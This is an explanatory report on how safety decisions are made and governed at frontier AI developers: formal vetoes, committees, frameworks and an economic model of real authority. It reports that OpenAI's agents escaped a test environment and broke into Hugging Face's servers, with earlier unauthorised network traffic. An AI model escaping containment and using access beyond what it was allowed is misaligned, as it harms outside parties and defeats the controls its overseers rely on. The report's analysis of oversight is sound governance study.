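# Who controls safety decisions inside frontier AI developers: formal authority, informal power and internal dissent

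## Safety decisions and the people who take part in them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory inside Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. China has several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

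California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines frontier developers in law. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the law counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a frontier developer as "large" if its revenue also exceeds $500 million a year. The bill's sponsors first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law mostly requires disclosure, through a written governance framework and reports of safety incidents. The company still decides whether a particular model is safe enough to train further or sell.

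Each company starts from its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. A framework still leaves much to judgement, so it matters who makes the judgements. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

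### Five kinds of safety decision

A safety decision is a decision to start, limit, delay or stop the training, internal use or release of a model based on the harm it might do, or to fund the work such a decision requires. A halt is a safety decision that stops or delays something. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI faced decisions about release, internal use, training, resources and outside inspection, so most of the examples can come from its record.

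Release decisions are the safety decisions that outsiders see. In August OpenAI slowed work on a model named Astra because of what it might do in cyberattacks, and a White House official said the company had volunteered the news to the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework, but that the safeguards were now good enough to launch it. OpenAI at first reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, which shows that a release decision can determine who gets which abilities as well as when.

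Employees often use a model before customers do, and allowing this internal use is also a safety decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its tests had missed. It cut off access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

A developer may need to halt a training run because a model still in training may already be able to run code and reach the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held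 back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Safety work also competes for computing power and staff. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). When the company moved research jobs into more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment jobs first, so other teams had to wait longer (alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended). Developers can also give safety work lower priority. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which studied the risks of future superintelligence, after the team's leaders left, Dataconomy recounts. Such choices attract less notice than a delayed launch, but they determine how much anyone will know when deciding whether to launch.

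OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them in the company, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

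Deciding not to pause is also a safety decision. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had previously committed to pausing training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that commitment in February.

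### The participants

Safety staff, whose main work is to assess or reduce the risks of models, are closest to the evidence. They run the tests, write up the results and watch the monitors. Some also have limited power to halt activities. When OpenAI's automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they do not need an executive to do so. OpenAI did not say what happens if the three teams disagree.

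Capability staff are the researchers and engineers whose main work is to make models more capable, and few people have their skills. In early 2025, a venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* repeated one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and put the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. These are an investor's impressions, based partly on hearsay. *Researchers United?* also cautions that there may be no employee who can stop a release alone, and that company leaders control the budgets. Safety and capability work also overlap in practice. Teaching Astra to refuse harmful requests, for example, involved training a model, which is what capability staff do.

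Research leaders direct both groups. They help decide which experiments get computing resources, and they can say with some authority whether a model is ready. They may also publicly disagree with their own company's pace. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that within days of Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

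The chief executive sets budgets and dates, appoints the research leaders and is responsible for the result, though the exact authority to approve a launch varies with each company's rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the company's slowdown in August. According to Axios, he wrote that the company had always promised to act if it "felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, a word that leaves him a lot of discretion.

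Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, but they know mostly what managers tell them. Shareholders normally elect directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a more elaborate arrangement. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. A board's formal right to dismiss the chief executive may have little effect if others resist. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held equity, Time reported.

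Investors and cloud suppliers are often the same firms. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that both get non-voting shares. Any influence they have must therefore come from Anthropic's need for their money and computing power. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Up to $120.5 billion of its spending is to go to SpaceXAI, a rival developer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic warned investors that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth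 could leave it short of cash. A long halt on a popular model would add to that risk.

### At-will employment and equity pay

Most employees in the United States work at will, which means either side may end the job at any time without notice or a stated reason, as long as the real reason is not an illegal one, such as discrimination. British law, which covers DeepMind's London staff, gives more protection after a qualifying period. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him the reason but put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns.

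Much of the pay at these companies is equity (shares, or options to buy them), which gives employees a financial reason to stay and a separate reason to dislike halts. Equity typically vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. An imaginary engineer with 40,000 unvested shares at $83, the price at which Anthropic sold stock in November 2026, would forfeit $3.3 million by leaving. If she stayed and a halt cut the share price by a tenth, she would lose $332,000 on paper.

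According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, Anthropic worries about this and asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. But a stock market listing also makes employees less financially dependent on the company, so they can more easily afford to resign. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's employees, except the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading.

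### One release, from test result to launch

Eight weeks before a launch, a safety engineer might run the standard hacking test on a model near the end of training and see it get full marks. The flaws used in the test have been public for some time, so she cannot tell whether the score reflects skill or memory. OpenAI had the same worry about Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, and its staff built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Later decisions about the engineer's model can depend on whether she asks for another week and more machines, and on whether her manager agrees.

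Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that a company gains from more time in the market with the best model, while its safety researchers gain confidence from more time testing, and that the two are at least in theory in tension. This tension may get worse. Anthropic has acknowledged that new models could develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

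Suppose she gets her week, and the model finds two unknown flaws and chains them into a working break-in. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in its safety framework is whether a model can find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Breaking into one system does not obviously meet that test. The safety team writes that the model may have crossed the line, and a research leader replies that the testers gave it hints. Whoever edits the safety team's sentence can slow the launch or keep it on schedule.

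The memo goes to the chief executive, who could launch on schedule, delay the launch, or narrow it. She delays it and halts further training in the meantime. The directors learn of this at their next meeting. They could insist on a longer delay or even replace her, but nearly everything they know about the danger comes from the same memo.

Someone at the imaginary company now has to carry out the chief executive's order to halt its jobs. A large developer runs many jobs at once, and after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI reviewed its own one at a time to decide which could safely resume. At the imaginary company, an engineer who thinks his run is harmless asks for an exemption. Another describes her run in a way that puts it just outside the order. Neither has refused the order, but the halt already covers less than the chief executive announced.

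Capability staff then retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the result depends on their effort and skill. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone has to decide whether a rate like that is high enough. An outside evaluator gets ten days with the model. It cannot block the launch, though a damning report might make launching embarrassing, and its findings are limited by the access and answers that employees give it.

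By the seventh week a competitor has launched, and an investor calls the chief executive to ask about the launch date. The cloud supplier could stop the launch by declining to host the model, but it is more likely to want the launch sooner because it sells the computing. The chief executive approves a launch in which only vetted customers get the hacking abilities. If the monitors show something alarming that night, an engineer on call can still withdraw the model or decide to wait until morning.

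The chief executive took two of these decisions herself. Her employees took most of the others, and under at-will employment she could have dismissed any of them for refusing, such as a safety engineer who would not clear the launch or a capability engineer who would not stop a run. She would then have needed a replacement who could do the work carefully without supervision. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and said that the company's talent "will need to be directed" even more towards checking them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. How far can an executive direct people she is free to dismiss, but whose skill and goodwill she needs to carry out her decisions?

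## Formal authority: who may decide under each company's rules

The chief executive in the imaginary launch could order a delay because her company's rules gave her that right. Formal authority is the right, under law, contract or company rules, to make a decision. It is easier to study than influence because companies write it down. But they do so in several places, including safety frameworks, corporate charters and agreements with regulators, and the versions do not always match.

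### Six rights over one decision

If a company announces that a committee "oversees" its launches, the committee may be able to stop a launch, or it may only hear about launches afterwards. Six different rights can hide behind such a word:

- The right to propose puts an option on the table. The safety engineer who asked for another week of testing used it.
- The right to be consulted lets someone give a view before another person decides. The decider can ignore it.
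- The right to decide settles the matter either way.
- A veto blocks a decision. Its holder can stop a launch but cannot order one.
- The right to reverse undoes a decision that someone has already taken, for instance by withdrawing a model from sale.
- The right to amend changes the rules, including the rules about who holds the other five rights.

The difference between consultation and a veto matters when an adviser says no and the executive wants to go ahead, so a policy is most useful if it settles that case in advance. The default matters too. If a launch goes ahead unless a committee objects, the committee has to spot any problem in time. An approval right, the stronger form of veto, requires the committee to say yes before the launch, so the staff who want to launch have to provide the evidence.

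### OpenAI's advisory group and its leadership

OpenAI has several layers of rules, and the one closest to the tests is its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025 in the version described here. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two danger levels. High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities could open unprecedented ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

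Before a covered model launches, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a review body inside the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. Staff also write a report on the planned safeguards, listing the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest other conditions.

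The advisory group therefore decides a few things itself. It makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It has only a right to be consulted on the launch, because its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership "for final decision-making". Under the framework, the group must also keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk of severe harm. Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

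The Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and is made up of directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released in 2024, and OpenAI promised it regular reports on later models and on monitoring after release. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also allowed the board to reverse the leadership's decisions.

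### The commitments of October 2025

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, says in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that OpenAI's nonprofit form made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in equity. In October 2025 the company moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have objected, but both agreed not to in return for commitments.

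The most important commitment for a launch is the veto in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The corporation also agreed to a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Bartlett found the arrangement unusual because the nonprofit is a minority shareholder, and thought it gave the committee a "pretty active role".

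The commitments also require the corporation's directors to decide safety and security issues based only on OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider the stockholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to the committee's members, but the memorandum does not extend it to the executives and engineers who prepare the decisions.

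If the nonprofit's board dislikes what the corporation does, a slower remedy is to replace the corporation's directors. It alone appoints them, and it can remove them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It keeps these powers for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up.

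The corporation's directors need the nonprofit's written approval to change the corporation's mission or its governance guidelines. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission, a change of control or a material cut in its own share rights. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Notice doesn't give the state a veto, but the attorney general could argue in court that reducing the committee's authority broke OpenAI's promise that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases.

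Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, said the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The restructuring did make that authority harder for OpenAI to withdraw quietly.

The committee's authority over training is less clear. Its explicit power is limited to halting releases, while its approval right covers "safety and security" actions, a phrase whose scope OpenAI has not publicly explained. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, has asked the company to publish the contract. The gap matters in practice because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, when there was no release to halt. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures, though OpenAI said the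 committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that the committee has used its powers. In the 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay, that its questions had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. The memorandum lets the committee *require* a delay, but Kolter spoke of requesting one, which may only be politeness between colleagues. Because he reported no pushback, his testimony doesn't show what would happen if the leadership refused.

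### Who sits on the committee, and what reaches it

When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the corporation's board. Altman sat on both boards, so he belonged to the body that can remove his supervisors. The two directors OpenAI added that summer also joined both boards. The campaign found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff. The corporation must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The nonprofit's directors therefore have the right to ask for staff.

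California's memorandum gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have at least one more director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, announced that he was joining that board and the committee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) mentions only the nonprofit. His appointment would meet the requirement if he has no seat on the corporation's board.

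Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its practices. His arrival gives the committee no new rights, but it adds someone who can read a technical report and notice what is missing.

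OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. But OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Read literally, this wording makes the advisory group's part in the required review optional.

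This would be a retreat from the April 2025 framework, under which every covered model's test results go to the advisory group before deployment. It could also be careless wording, and a sentence on a website cannot cancel the committee's contract. Still, "may" lets someone choose which cases to escalate, and the sentence does not identify that person.

### Anthropic's executives, board and trust

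Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model was safe enough to proceed with. They had to share the decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward. The board and the trust could therefore object in time, but the policy gave neither an explicit veto. The same two executives proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trust.

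The trust's main power is to elect most of the board. If the trustees objected to a launch, they could eventually replace directors, and the new board could replace the chief executive, but this would take far longer than a launch does. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

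### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Directors and shareholders keep their ordinary powers over any decision that a safety framework does not cover. At Meta, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also holds most of the shareholder votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, the parent company of Google and owner of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. These owners could overrule any safety committee at their companies, whatever the framework provides.

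In the table, "undisclosed" means that outsiders have asked for the information but the company had not published it by September 2026. A dash means only that the holder of the right is unconfirmed; the company may well have published that information.

| Company | Propose | Be consulted | Decide | Veto | Reverse | Amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Safety and Security Committee; contract terms undisclosed | Board, under the 2023 framework; nonprofit can also replace the corporation's directors | Frameworks: OpenAI. Corporation's mission: needs the nonprofit's written approval |
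| Anthropic (October 2024 policy) | — | Trust, on changes to the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | — | Board, by its general powers | Board, after consulting the trust |
| Google DeepMind | — | — | — | — | Google and Alphabet, as owners | — |
| Meta | — | — | — | — | Board; Zuckerberg holds most shareholder votes | — |
| SpaceXAI | — | — | — | — | SpaceX, which Musk controls | — |

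### How an outside evaluation scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, derived 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons to support the scores. The criteria fell into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision.

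Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On governance alone the median was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%, the largest gap for any group of criteria. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, whereas methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, the low governance scores are harder to excuse, because companies can write down who has a veto without any scientific advance.

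For most of the companies, the researchers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. They also scored each company on whether it had a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for documenting a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar one. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

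Vague wording also shifts authority to the people who interpret it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for significant steps like pausing development. A rule that forbids launching a model with "unacceptable" risk leaves the decision to whoever judges what is acceptable, even if the rule appears to bind that person.

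The scores are based on companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match practice. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. A company with careful habits and a thin policy would score badly. Low scores may also be natural in a young field. The evaluation is good evidence that outsiders often cannot tell who decides, but we can infer little from it about how good the decisions are.

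### The right to amend

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew the pledge to pause. It relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The change let the company choose whether to halt in cases where the old policy would have required it, and nobody had to veto a halt or overrule the safety staff.

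Anthropic's reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone and that one company's commitments made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead. This argument is serious because if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the next year's stronger models will come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the pause may have made nobody safer.

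Chris Painter of METR told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In December, Stelling and colleagues had already warned that standards could weaken across the industry because several developers measured risk relative to their competitors. Each company could justify lowering its standards by pointing to another's conduct. A pledge to pause is most useful when competition is fierce, since a company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind. The new condition releases Anthropic from its pledge in just that situation. Kaplan may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but a rule with that exception constrains the company much less.

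OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception with stricter conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A company can also weaken a rule by failing to update it. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had one. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising safeguards it should have written down beforehand.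 The old text also did not mention the committee's power to halt releases.

In May 2026 OpenAI published another rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it applies mainly to models released outside the company and makes outside testing optional. OpenAI says the two work together, and that the older framework covers cases where its practice goes beyond the law. The difference matters because breaching the newer framework exposes the company to penalties under SB 53, which Stelling and colleagues put at up to $1 million per violation.

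The newer framework lets seven parties propose changes, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are required. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the section on approval names no one who must approve them. OpenAI cannot end its memorandum with California without the attorney general's written consent, but it needs no one's consent to rewrite the framework that SB 53 enforces, as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

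## Real authority: who decides in practice

A committee with the power to halt a release can use it well only if its members know when a release is dangerous. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models what happens when the person with the right to decide knows less than the people who report to her. It defines real authority as effective control over decisions, which the holder of the formal right may not have. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

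### Control and initiative

Aghion and Tirole's model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks into the options. They can carry out at most one of three or more projects, which all look alike at first. Each project would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as a better career. Some are bad enough that a person who can't tell the projects apart would rather do nothing than pick at random.

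Each of them then chooses how hard to investigate. The superior learns every project's payoffs with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns them with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than no project. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

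Two numbers, α and β, measure how far the superior's and subordinate's interests agree. The superior makes a profit of B from her favourite project, and the subordinate gets a benefit of b from his. On average, she gets αB when his favourite goes ahead, and he gets βb when hers does. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, where 1 means full agreement. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, one that benefits the superior and one that benefits the subordinate, and α and β both equal the chance that these are the same project.

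Their payoffs are:

Superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

Each line starts with the cases in which the superior knows enough to choose, then adds those in which she relies on the subordinate, and ends with the cost of effort to the person the line describes. That cost rises more and more steeply, so neither aims for certainty.

The superior gains B if she learns the answer, but she could have expected αeB by relying on her subordinate. She therefore investigates until the marginal burden of her effort equals its expected benefit, (1 − αe)B. She checks more when the stakes are high, when their interests diverge, or when he does little work. His effort benefits him only if she has not found her own answer, so he works until the marginal burden of his effort equals (1 − E)b. When she investigates more, she gains control, but he has less reason to look for the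 answer himself.

Checking doesn't always discourage people in this way. In the usual economic models of monitoring, everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money, and more checking improves behaviour. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate is looking for something nobody knows yet. Safety work includes both kinds of task. An executive who checks whether an evaluator ran a required test won't discourage him from running it. But finding a failure nobody has thought of takes initiative, and he may search less if he expects executives to rely on their own analysis whatever he finds.

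The superior can also delegate the decision. The subordinate's preferred option then goes ahead whenever he is informed, and the superior's only when he is not. He works harder because she cannot overrule him, and she investigates less. Aghion and Tirole conclude that delegation suits decisions that matter more to the subordinate than to the superior, or on which she can trust him. By that standard, a chief executive would be unwise to delegate the decision on a major launch to the team that wants it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms delegates a much narrower decision to its staff. If the model is right, the rule also gives them more reason to investigate an alarm.

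### Who decides when the executive is busy

Suppose E is 0.3 and e is 0.8. The executive knows enough to decide for herself in 30% of cases. In the other 70%, the subordinate is informed 80% of the time, so he effectively decides 56% of all cases. Neither is informed in the remaining 14%. The executive approved every project that went ahead but chose only about a third of them herself.

She then takes on more work, and E falls to 0.1. If the subordinate's effort stays the same, his share rises to 72%. In the model he would also work harder, because she is now less likely to overrule him. The last row of the table assumes that e rises to 0.9.

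| Situation | E | e | Executive decides | Subordinate decides | Nobody is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workload | 0.3 | 0.8 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Overloaded executive | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| Overloaded executive, harder-working subordinate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |

Whether she loses by this depends on α. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her, leaving aside the cost of effort. If α is 0.5, her expected payoff falls from 58 with an ordinary workload to 50.5 when she is overloaded and he works harder. If α is 0.9, it rises from 80.4 to 82.9, so an executive who can trust her subordinate may do better when she knows less.

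In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run firm always has a superior with too many people to supervise. Her subordinates believe that she will leave them alone. They would not believe her if she only promised not to interfere, since she could change her mind.

### Evaluators and launch teams

If the informed subordinate is a safety evaluator who proposes another month of testing, his recommendation becomes the company's decision in 56% of cases, even though he has no right to decide anything. He has even more control when the executive is busier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could similarly decide most launches if the leadership rarely knows enough to disagree.

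If the informed subordinate is the team that wants to launch, the same 56% goes to people whose equity and reputations may depend on launching. The executive shares many of their interests, so α may be high, but it measures only whether the team's choice is good for her. If the harm from a launch would fall on outsiders, she and the team could agree completely and still make a terrible decision.

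In the model, nothing happens when nobody is informed. But if a company launches unless someone objects, those cases, 14% or 18% of the total, become launches that nobody understands. Giving someone the right to approve launches restores the model's safer default.

A company can also have evidence of a problem before anyone with the power to act understands it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, nobody in a position to act had recognised what the evidence meant.

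Aghion and Tirole also consider whether a subordinate would share early information that made it easier for the superior to investigate. He gains by sharing only if β is greater than e, meaning that he expects more from her informed choice than from the chance to propose his own favourite. For example, a launch team with e at 0.8 would share what it knows if β is 0.9, but would do better to keep quiet if β is 0.5. The executive therefore hears least from the people whose interests differ most from hers, even though she most needs to check them.

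Deadlines have a similar effect. In another version of the model, a product sells only until a better one replaces it, so every day the superior spends checking the proposal is a day of lost profit. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops checking and approves it. A subordinate with a bad project might submit it late to avoid scrutiny, though the superior could treat the lateness as a warning. Frontier models can lose their lead within months, so the people who write launch proposals probably have more control than they would in a slower industry.

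But executives do not always defer to the better-informed employee. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next. The employees said the executives added no new security protocols and told them the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously but recognised a need to move faster.

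In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior would have accepted the employees' proposal. Perhaps the executives thought they already knew enough, or cared more about the schedule than about the risk. The model also assumes that rejecting a project leaves everyone safely where they were, but here the tests kept running without the extra monitoring that the executives had turned down.

Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, what Brockman and Stuckey know affects those decisions more than what Altman knows, even though both work under him.

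Aghion and Tirole suggest a measure of real authority that an outsider could use, which is to count how often superiors overrule subordinates, while allowing for the proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The two delays that Zico Kolter's committee requested are encouraging by their standard, but harder to interpret by Aghion and Tirole's, because the committee might have asked only for delays it expected to get.

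### What the basic model leaves out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can be selfish and withhold information, but he cannot deceive anyone with a false report. Either his superior can check any fact he reports without effort, or she treats his advice as only a suggestion. She may therefore be uninformed, but she is never misinformed. In the imaginary launch, by contrast, someone could soften the safety team's sentence before the memo reached the chief executive. She would then feel informed and might decide with more confidence than an executive who knew nothing.

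The basic model also has only one superior, whereas a team launching an AI model may have to satisfy a chief executive, a committee and a partner company. Aghion and Tirole briefly discuss cases with several superiors. If the superiors want the same thing and share the profits, each may leave the checking to the others, though with some cost structures having more superiors does improve the checking. If they want different things, one may veto the project, or the subordinate may play them off against each other.

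Approving a proposal without understanding it makes sense only if the subordinate's preferred project is, on average, at least as good for the superior as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention that it could sometimes be much worse, and give this as a reason for the superior to keep the right to decide. A launch that might cause a catastrophe could be such a case. An uninformed executive should then refuse, however well informed the team seems.

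Finally, once someone in the model has chosen a project, it happens. Nobody ignores the decision or carries it out badly.

### Orders that staff accept

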